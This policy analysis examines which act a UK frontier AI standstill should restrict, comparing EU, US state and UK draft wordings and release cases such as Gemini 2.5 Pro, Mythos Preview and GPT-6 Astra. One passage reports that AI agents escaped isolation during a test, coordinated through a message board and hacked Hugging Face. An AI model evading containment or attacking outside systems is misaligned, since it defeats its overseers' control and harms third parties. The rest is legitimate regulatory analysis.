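# Which act a UK frontier AI standstill should restrict

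## What a standstill is and the steps between training and use

A standstill, or hold, is a legal bar on taking a specified step with an AI model while a public authority reviews that model. The bar lifts when the review ends or a time limit passes. Proposed standstills apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The United Kingdom has no standstill in force as of December 2026. A committee of MPs recommended in November giving a new regulator the power to delay or prohibit "deployment", but that word covers several different acts, from letting staff use a model in their daily work to putting a copy online for anyone to download. A UK law would have to specify which of these acts the standstill restricts.

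Competition law has used standstills for decades. Under the EU's merger rules, companies above certain turnover thresholds must notify the European Commission of a planned merger and may not complete it until the Commission clears it. The rule specifies which act is forbidden (completing the merger), what starts the review (the notification) and which companies are covered (those above the thresholds).

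An AI standstill law has to define the same three things. The *release event* is the act the law forbids while the hold lasts. The *review trigger* is the fact or act that starts the review. *Coverage* is the set of models the law applies to. The rule "No frontier model may be released without a safety review" defines none of them. It leaves open whether a preview for fifty chosen customers is a release, whether the review begins when training ends or when the developer fixes a launch date, and whether a much smaller model that performs almost as well still counts as frontier.

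The act that triggers a review need not be the act the law forbids. A law could start a review as soon as a training run passes a certain size and still forbid only the publication of the finished model. The trigger has to come before release, because otherwise the authority first hears of a model after the act it wanted to hold back has happened. An update to a model already on sale may also be a sensible trigger, even though the model has already launched. The law must then settle whether the hold applies only to the new version or to the old one as well.

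*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary framework from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, builds this separation into its web form. A developer picks the type of model, then the type of release, and then indicates whether the release is a significant update to something that already exists.

### From pre-training to published weights

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, code and images and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Laws often identify frontier models by the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

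Further training then adjusts the same weights using smaller and more selective material, such as worked examples, human ratings and tasks with answers that a computer can check. This is how a model learns to follow instructions, operate software tools and refuse certain requests. A version made from an existing model this way is called a fine-tune, and it usually takes far less computing than the original. The original developer or anyone else who has the weights can make one. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers.

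People usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes the software, tools, instructions and safeguards around it. Safeguards limit what users can obtain. Some are part of the model's weights, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters on questions and answers or checks on who holds an account, run in the developer's own software. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained safeguards, and can remove them with further training.

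The table follows one model through the steps that a standstill might restrict. The API (application programming interface) in the sixth row lets other people's software send requests to a model on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls.

| Step | Who gains access | What they can do | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The staff who run it | Try out unfinished copies | Yes, by stopping the run and deleting the weights |
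| Further training | The same staff, often with contractors who rate answers | Change skills and behaviour | Yes, by going back to an earlier copy |
| Safety testing | Internal testers and invited outsiders | Probe the model, sometimes with safeguards off and tools on | Access, yes; anything the model does outside the test environment, no |
| Internal use | Employees, and the automated agents they set to work | Write code, run experiments, help to build the next model | Access, yes; the work is already in the company's products and research |
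| Selected outside users | Customers or partners whom the developer has chosen | Use the model over a network, usually under contract | Yes, by closing a small number of accounts |
| API launch | Anyone who can open an account | Send requests at scale and build software on the model | Yes, though customers' software stops working |
| Product integration | Users of the product, who may not know which model is inside | Use the model together with the product's tools and data | Partly; each product maker has to replace the model |
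| Publication of weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Run, alter and copy the model, and remove its safeguards | No |

The rows follow the typical order, which can vary. Some developers publish weights on the first day, many never publish them, and a company can use a model internally before its testers have finished.

Switching off an API is valuable because it ends new use, but users keep what they have already obtained. Someone who asked for working attack code still has it, and a rival who has collected a model's answers can go on training another model with them. Even so, the developer, or a regulator with the right power, can still cut off access to the model. Neither can do so once the weights are published. Partnership on AI notes in its guidance that after open release the original developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build with the weights.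 A hold before publication therefore preserves a means of control that no later order can restore, whereas a hold before an API launch mainly protects against harm done between the launch and the moment someone notices a problem.

AI models can cause harm before public launch, so the table is not a scale of danger that starts at zero and rises with each row. In July 2026 AI agents (systems in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, largely unsupervised) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that around 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that 700 of them carried out the attack. This harm occurred at the step in the table's third row, so a ban on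 public launch would not have prevented it, however strictly Parliament had worded the ban.

### Earlier attempts to put release in order

Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, proposed a scale for describing access to AI models in her 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Until then, people had mostly described models as open or closed. Her scale runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open models, whose developers also publish material such as the training data and code. She described a trade-off in which the developer gives up control over misuse as access widens, while outsiders become able to inspect and improve the model.

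Partnership on AI uses four categories. In *closed development*, only internal staff and a limited number of outside testers have access. *Restricted API and hosted access* covers models that people can use through a controlled service without possessing them. *Open access* means the public gets at least the weights. *Research release* is for demonstrations and early artefacts that would need significant further work before commercial use, so this category depends on the purpose and maturity of what the developer releases as well as on who receives it.

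These categories are a good starting point for a drafter, but they need refining because they combine steps that a standstill may need to treat differently. Closed development covers both a model that three engineers are probing in a locked-down test environment and a model that already writes much of a company's code. Restricted access covers both a model offered to twenty vetted banks and one offered to anyone with a credit card. This hardly matters in voluntary guidance, where a developer can revisit the form at each stage of a rollout, as Partnership on AI asks developers to do, but in a statute the categories would determine who has broken the law.

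### The UK position in December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons on 12 October, the minister for AI said that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and confirmed that they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026). AISI evaluates models by agreement with the developers. The minister described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's access to models before release, which would be unnecessary if AISI had a statutory right of access.

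ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, found in September that AISI has no statutory power. The committee also found that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. A developer could therefore lawfully release a system the day after AISI found something alarming in it. The committee recommends a single independent oversight body with a statutory basis, which would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions. ITPro's account of those powers does not include an express power to hold back a release.

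The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came much closer to a standstill in its November report, *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could do four things:

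- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit deployment
- suspend a service where nobody can control the risks.

Ministers would decide what level of risk the country accepts, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

Of the three questions, the report is strongest on the trigger. Developers of high-risk systems would face a new assessment after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. Safeguards and use can change while the weights stay the same, for example, when a developer loosens a filter or a hospital starts using a model that had only drafted marketing copy. On coverage, the committee refers to "designated" high-risk systems, and the first of the ten weaknesses it identifies is that the UK has no definitions of unacceptable harms and risk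 thresholds. The committee is less precise about the release event. "Deployment" could begin with internal use or only with outside customers, and SCL's summary supports both readings, since the committee lists poor controls on "internal deployment" as one weakness and the absence of mandatory assessment before deployment as another. It also lists irreversible releases as a separate weakness, which fits the last row of the table.

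The government does not have to accept these recommendations. It has added a clause on AI to a bill that was already in Parliament.

### The October clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security duties of essential services such as energy, health and water. The government introduced it in November 2025, the Commons passed it in June 2026 and a Lords committee was examining it in early September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025). At that point something like a standstill seemed possible. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Peers made their own proposals, including amendments on statutory powers for AISI.

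By 12 October the government's language was softer. Narayan said in a statement that it was "considering" how the Bill could deal with AI incidents and near misses. In a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, which amounts to asking for a voluntary standstill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

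She objected a week before the government tabled the clause on 19 October, so she could not take its text into account. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those who refuse. On her reading, a foreign developer could come within the Bill as a "critical supplier" once an energy company or data centre uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, described a narrower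 power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both could be right if such an incident triggers the power and the power then allows inspection and testing. The minister did not settle the question when the MP Chi Onwurah asked him for an example of what the clause would capture. He replied that he might have to write to her.

The accounts all describe powers to inspect, test and gather information, but none describes a power to delay or forbid a release, which a standstill would need. The best evidence that the clause contains no such power is that Smith does not mention one. She was arguing that the clause gives the state too much power, and a power to block launches would have been her strongest example. A sanction for refusing a test does not amount to a hold, because a developer that cooperates fully may launch whenever it likes.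 If Miller is right about the trigger, the clause also applies too late for a standstill, after a system in use has gone wrong. Secondary legislation will fill in detail, but it cannot create a power to hold releases unless the Act provides for one.

The Lords added the clause to the Bill, and MPs had debated the Bill by the end of November. The Bill was not yet law at the start of December, when the government promised in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* to pass it and to table one more amendment, on a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. In the same announcement, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but companies remained free to decline.

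## How existing laws and UK drafts word the restricted act

The MPs who asked for a power to delay "deployment" used a word that has no general definition in UK law. Parliament could define it or choose another verb, and a legislature or court has already worked out a meaning for several of the alternatives. The differences show only in particular cases, so it helps to test each verb on the same five: a paid API launch, a free preview for twenty firms, a download of the weights, use by the developer's own staff, and access for an outside safety tester. Any worthwhile standstill would cover the API launch and the download but exempt the tester, because the review needs the tester's findings. The verbs differ most on whether they cover the free preview and staff use.

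### Making available and placing on the market

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses terms from product-safety law. Article 3 defines *making available on the market* as supplying an AI system or general-purpose AI model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. *Placing on the market* means making a system or model available on that market for the first time. *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for first use, for its intended purpose, directly to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use.

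A free preview for twenty firms counts as "making available" because the price and the number of customers don't matter. The commercial condition might exclude a university that publishes weights purely for research. It would rarely exclude a frontier developer, since a company that gives a model away usually does so as part of its business.

The word "first" matters more for a standstill, because a developer can place a given model on the market only once. If it opens a preview to twenty firms in March and a public API in June, the preview is the placing on the market, and the June launch counts only as making available. A hold on placing on the market would stop the preview, which is good if the authority wants to see the model before anyone outside has it. But if the authority cleared the preview because twenty known customers posed little risk, it could not use that hold to stop the June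 launch. A hold on *making available* would also cover the June launch, because every new supply counts, but the law would then have to specify which new supplies need a new clearance.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission listed ways a developer can place a general-purpose model on the market, including through software libraries, APIs, direct downloads, physical copies, cloud services, copies on a customer's own machines, and chatbots or mobile apps that use the model. The list is worth copying into a UK schedule because a company that keeps the weights on its own servers could then not argue that it hasn't supplied a model. The Commission also included a company's internal use of a model when the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

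"Putting into service" includes supply for own use, so it seems the natural term for use by a developer's own staff, but it applies only to systems. A coding assistant that a developer builds around its model and gives to its engineers is a system, but the bare model is not. The definition's reference to an "intended purpose" is also awkward for a general-purpose research agent, whose purpose may change with each task researchers give it.

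The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the twenty firms were using a preview model for their own business, the developer could not easily claim the exemption by calling the preview a test.

UK courts would be familiar with these terms. The Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016, for example, define "making available on the market" in nearly the same words.

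Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, used "made available" without "on the market" in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives the text as of August. An AI product or service that counts as a "relevant digital service" would need AISI's assessment and approval "before it is made available within the United Kingdom". Approval would require showing that it cannot cross certain "red lines". These include evading human oversight or shutdown, carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and helping hostile states or groups develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for such attacks.

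This draft is the closest of the UK drafts to a standstill, because it keeps a model out of the country until a public body has cleared it. It also leaves out "commercial activity", so it would cover a free upload by a non-commercial group.

The clause does not define "made available", and read literally it forbids giving the model to an outside tester, or even to AISI, before AISI has approved it. A court would presumably read the clause to allow access for AISI, but a private testing firm should not have to rely on a similar reading. The clause sets no time limit for the review, so a slow review amounts to a ban. It also places the duty on the "product or service" rather than on a person, so it is unclear who is in breach when, for example, a British firm builds an app on an American company's model.

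The red-lines clause is weaker still in what it covers. The term "relevant digital service" comes from the existing cyber security regulations and was written with search engines and online marketplaces in mind. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a separate amendment to find out whether the term included generative AI models. If it does not, the clause could apply to almost nothing, however well it defines the release event.

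Peers were considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in Grand Committee, which does not hold votes, so an amendment that the government opposed could not pass there. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill was at report stage in the Lords in late September. The government's October clause reportedly left out the proposed approval requirement.

### Deploying

American legislators have preferred the word "deploy", but have given it different meanings. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, did not use the word in its central prohibition. If there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would have barred a developer from making a covered model available for commercial or public use. It would also have barred the developer, including its own staff, from using the model for anything except training, reasonable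 evaluation or compliance with the law.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines deployment more narrowly, as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with ...". It excludes doing so for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model.

SB 53's definition is the neatest. "Use" covers the API, and "modification" and "copying" cover the download, so nobody has to argue about whether a file is a product. The definition expressly exempts testers. The developer's employees are not third parties, so their use is not deployment (SB 53 deals with internal use separately). The tester exemption's weak point is the phrase "primary purpose". Suppose the twenty firms in a preview use the model for their daily work and also send the developer a weekly feedback form. The developer will be tempted to call this evaluation.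 A UK version could limit the exemption to people whom the developer has engaged to test the model and who may not use its output for anything else.

SB 53 requires developers to publish information when they deploy a model, but it does not make them wait before deploying. Developers have therefore had little reason to dispute what counts as deployment. They would have much more reason to if anything that counted had to be delayed by two months.

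The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly. The definition covered using a frontier model, or making it foreseeably available to one or more third parties, except to train or develop that model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law. Under this definition, a developer deploys a model when its engineers start writing production code with it. Using the model to help build a successor arguably counts too, because the development exception covers only work on "the" frontier model being used. The word "foreseeably" is also useful because it would cover a developer that leaves weights where it can expect others to take them.

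Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that modelled it on California's SB 53. If the amended definition follows California's as closely as the rest of the Act does, it no longer covers the developer's own use. A UK drafter who wants to cite New York law should quote the amended text, but the unamended 2025 wording is still the best short model for a definition that includes internal use.

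Clement-Jones's clause on AISI, which UK Parliament lists as a new amendment in August, used "deployment" without defining it. Under the clause, AISI could set safety standards for certain frontier systems and inspect those systems. If a system failed to conform, AISI could require its provider or operator to take remedial action, "including suspending or restricting the provision or deployment of the system". Ministers would specify by regulations which systems were "frontier", using training compute, capabilities or other criteria.

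"Provision or deployment" is broader than either word alone. "Provision" clearly covers an API, a preview and a download. "Deployment" could mean using the system, including in the developer's own offices, since the word would otherwise add little. The word "including" would also let AISI order some other remedy if a court read both nouns narrowly.

It has a different problem as a standstill, because nothing stops until AISI acts. The powers would apply only where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities, and only after the system had failed a standard. The clause also required regulations on notice, representations and appeals. These properly protect the developer, but a company could publish its weights while the notice was still pending. The October clause seems to have left this power out too.

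Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the last-resort clause, or "kill switch", in the Commons. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could gain powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre", in an emergency. The amendment defined "used or deployed" as made available either to "a substantial number of individuals within the United Kingdom" or to providers and operators of essential services.

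The number of users is a poor test for a standstill. A preview for twenty firms would probably fall outside the standstill, unless one of them ran something like a power network. A developer could stay just below the number a court thought "substantial" and still reach the twenty customers with the most use for a dangerous capability. The second limb is a better test because it depends on who the users are.

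The definition of an emergency also worked against one of the clause's purposes. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and backed the amendment, said it would help if the government believed superintelligent AI was being developed on UK soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But there was an emergency only if a "used or deployed" system had contributed to a compromise of important networks. A model still in development and available only to a small team would not normally meet that definition, so ministers could not have used the power against it.

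Eleven MPs supported the clause, and the Commons passed the Bill without it. Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords in September, calling it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office replied that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere (BBC, quoted in Mondaq, 2026). By November, TechRadar's opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* described the proposal as "gone".

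The Cabinet Office's objection also partly applies to a standstill, because a UK standstill cannot stop a foreign laboratory from building a model. But it can keep that model out of UK products for a time, and it does not require anyone to switch off a service that hospitals already depend on, which is the most damaging part of a kill switch.

### Developing and operating

Sobel's other proposal, a private member's bill he introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Drafted by ControlAI, it would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq, the bill would ban such systems entirely and provide for monitoring and restricting the resources needed to build them.

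"Operation" has no special definition in the drafts discussed here, and its ordinary meaning is running the system. It covers the developer's staff without any argument about third parties or markets, and it also covers safety testers, who have to run a model to test it. But someone who only uploads a file of weights is not operating anything, so a law that used "operate" alone would miss the one release that nobody can reverse. Adding "deployment" probably fills that gap, and adding "development" extends the restriction back to training.

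With verbs this broad, the scope of a ban depends on which systems it covers. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a superintelligence system as one that can seriously damage UK security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police in their functions. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will meet that definition, so a developer might learn that it had broken the ban on development only when it tested the model. Evidently to address this problem, the bill also lets ministers specify "precursor resources", which are inputs measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput that an authority can count in advance.

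The list is too long for a standstill. A hold assumes there is a finished or nearly finished model to review, and a ban on development would prevent that model from being built. Private members' bills also seldom become law without government support, and the government has shown no sign of offering any.

### Supplying and possessing

UK criminal law uses shorter verbs. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The definition of a generator includes programs and information in electronic form, so it can cover a file of model weights, and "adapt" covers fine-tuning an ordinary image model to generate such images.

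That list suits an object with no lawful use. Parliament wants nobody to have such a generator, so it can forbid all dealings with it and then make exceptions. Even so, testing needed an exception, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised bodies check whether models could produce this material. A frontier model, by contrast, has many lawful uses. A ban on possession would put the developer in breach as soon as training ended, along with the cloud company storing the file, although both have to keep the model if anyone is to review it.

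"Supply" looks more promising, but it may not cover access through an API. In *R v Maginnis* (1987), a drugs case, the House of Lords held that supplying something means more than transferring physical control of it. The recipient must also be able to use it for their own purposes. Letting someone download a model fits this well, but an API customer receives only answers, while the model stays where it is. A court might read "supply" more broadly in a law about AI, but a drafter can make sure API access is covered by writing "supply, or provide access to".

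Peers chose "supply" for chatbots in March 2026. They voted by 203 to 148 for Kidron's amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, according to de Wolfe in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. The amendment would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes or offers advice on terrorism, or to supply a chatbot without assessing its risks and mitigating those identified. The risk requirement resembles a release condition because the developer has to meet it before supplying the chatbot, but the developer does the assessment itself and doesn't need any authority's approval.

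Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offences required neither intent nor knowledge and would apply only to companies based in the UK. He also argued that "there is no stable technological line" between one category of chatbot and another. Peers also approved his alternative, which would let ministers amend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Kidron complained that this "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

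The Lords vote shows which verb peers were willing to use, but it does not prove that the offence is in force, because a Lords amendment survives only if the Commons agrees to it. The printed Act is the only safe source for the final wording of this amendment and the image-generator offence.

### Restricting the customer instead

The government's own amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill take a different approach, which the AI debate has largely overlooked. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) sets out "vendor-related directions". A minister could order an organisation that carries on or supports an essential activity to stop using a supplier's goods or services if they could create a national security risk. The order could also forbid their "installation" or "taking up", or require their removal. These directions could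 apply whether or not the supplier was in the UK.

These clauses do not single out AI, but a direction could evidently bar a water company from connecting a particular model to its control systems. The advantage is that the company under the direction is in the UK and easy to find. A direction could also stop the company from installing weights that are already public, but it could not stop the developer from offering the model to everyone else or an attacker from using it.

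One of the amendments comes close to the merger procedure. It would let ministers set up a mandatory referral scheme, under which customers would have to refer certain transactions, including proposed ones, for a decision. Regulations could set a period for that decision and allow the minister to extend or pause it. The amendment does not expressly bar completion of the transaction in the meantime. Adding that bar would create a standstill on essential services' purchases of AI, which could operate alongside a hold on the developer.

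### The definitions on five acts

The table assumes that the law covers the model and that the act takes place where the law applies. Where a draft does not define its verbs, the table uses their most natural reading.

| Wording | Paid API launch | Free preview for twenty firms | Download of weights | Use by developer's own staff | Access for a safety tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: making available on the market | Yes | Yes | Yes, if part of a commercial activity | Generally no | Generally no, before market release |
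| EU: placing on the market | Yes, if first | Yes, if first | Yes, if first | Only in the Commission's special cases | Generally no |
| EU: putting into service | Only as part of a system | Only as part of a system | No, for weights alone | Yes, for a system | Generally no |
| Kidron: "made available within the United Kingdom" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes, read literally |
| Clement-Jones: "provision or deployment" | Yes | Yes | Yes, but too late once copied | Probably | Unclear |
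| Sobel's last-resort clause: "used or deployed" | Yes, with enough UK users or an essential service | Only if an essential service takes part | Only for copies run in a data centre | Probably not | No |
| Sobel's bill: development, deployment and operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply, as in *Maginnis* | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No | Only if the tester receives a copy |
| Possess | Yes, from the end of training | Yes, from the end of training | Yes, and so does each downloader | Yes | Yes |
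| California SB 53: deploy | Yes | Yes, unless mainly for evaluation | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text: deploy | Yes | Yes, unless for evaluation | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed): use or make available | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |

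## Public launch, previews and access for selected users

Most of the wordings compared above would treat a free preview for twenty firms as a release. Parliament may want to exempt such previews, because twenty firms are not the public and a developer may discover a problem before releasing the model more widely. But the same argument applies to thirty firms, and then to three hundred. A law that exempts limited access from the standstill therefore has to define it, either by the number of outside users or by who they are.

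### What developers call limited access

Developers already have names for the stages of release, though they did not choose them for legal use. *General availability* means that anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee can use the model, and that the developer promises a stable version fit for everyday work. A *preview* gives access to a version the developer may still change. An *experimental release* is a rougher preview, offered mainly to collect feedback. *Trusted access* is open only to users the developer has selected or vetted, usually because the model has a dangerous skill. *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Çelebi, 2026) reports a typical case from April 2026, when OpenAI began offering a model specialised in computer security to "critical cyber defenders". *Evaluator access* is for people who test the model and report what they find.

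General availability, preview and experimental release mostly describe how finished the product is, while trusted access and evaluator access describe who may use it. The word "preview" therefore does not indicate how many people can use a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview was open to the public in 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview went to about fifty organisations in 2026. The categories also overlap, since a trusted customer who reports bugs is much like an evaluator, and an experimental release with open sign-up can reach as many people as a finished product.

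### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it the company's most intelligent model and said it was available immediately to paying subscribers in the Gemini app and in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. Four days later Google opened it to every free user of the app, as Li reported in *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*. TIME puts the number of those users in the hundreds of millions.

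Google had not published a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes a model's safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, and would publish the card at the production launch. She also said Google had already run safety tests. Delaying the card would be reasonable for a limited release, but Google had removed the limit five days earlier.

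Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, along with a "preview" version of the model that PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes as essentially the same. The card had only a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found significant though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It credited "third-party external testers" in the new pages but did not name them.

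Nobody outside knew whether AISI had been one of them. Fortune (2025) had asked Google in April whether British or American government evaluators had the model, and got no direct answer. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI laboratory. The press reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed it, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including some from the devolved legislatures. One signatory was Baroness Kidron, who a year later tabled the clause on AI services "made available" in the UK.

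The letter's signatories accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies that signed the commitments promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain what part governments played. The letter's signatories wanted Google to accept that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of every release and when they did their work.

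According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI". It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, because the first gives no date for the checks. The wording of the commitments also gave Google a fair defence, since "as appropriate" leaves a developer room to decide whether outside evaluators see a model before release. Its defence was weaker on explaining the role of governments, which it did five months late.

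The charge about testing depends on when Google deployed the model. If it did so on 25 March, AISI's testing came too late. If it did so twelve weeks later, on 17 June, when *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) announced general availability, the model card was already out and AISI may well have finished. The 17 June version was identical to the 5 June preview, and the announcement listed GitHub, Replit and other developer tools that were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. A hold on general availability would therefore have delayed only the label and a promise of stability.

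The parliamentarians' test of public accessibility gives the right answer here, but it would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, because the public never had access to it.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and had no plan to make it generally available. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it gave access to organisations that could use the model to repair their own software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so an authority that waited for the announcement would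 have acted after the release.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In October, Anthropic made the project part of a three-tier verification programme, to which security professionals apply. The programme covers the later Mythos 5.1 and new models as they come out.

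OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions more tightly than access to the rest of the model. On 7 August, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did reach that level. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September OpenAI told reporters that only a handful of partners, which it called "alpha testers", would get the most advanced cyber functions, according to Fortune (2026). It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI planned to widen access to the cyber functions later through Daybreak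 Blue, its programme for defenders, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

Astra was available to the public and, through trusted access, to alpha testers at the same time, with different safeguards for each group. A law based only on whether "the model" has been released would miss the alpha testers' access to the more dangerous version.

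### The case for leaving limited access alone

Supporters of an exemption can argue that limited access yields evidence, that the developer can withdraw it, and that it lets defenders prepare.

Giving selected users access does yield evidence. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, far more than a review team could have found in a test. But these partners were careful organisations using the model to fix their own software. Anthropic chose them because they were unlikely to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what the public would do. The developer also collects the evidence itself. Anthropic undertook to report publicly within 90 days, but it had no obligation to report to a UK regulator. An exemption that rests on such evidence should require the developer to share it with the reviewing authority.

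Ease of withdrawal is a weaker reason than it seems for treating access for selected users differently from a public launch, because a developer can also withdraw a hosted model quickly from a large number of customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer that same day. When a model has only a small group of users, though, fewer businesses lose a tool they rely on if it is withdrawn.

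The developer also has to know who is using the model. A handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practice to guess the model's location. They still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

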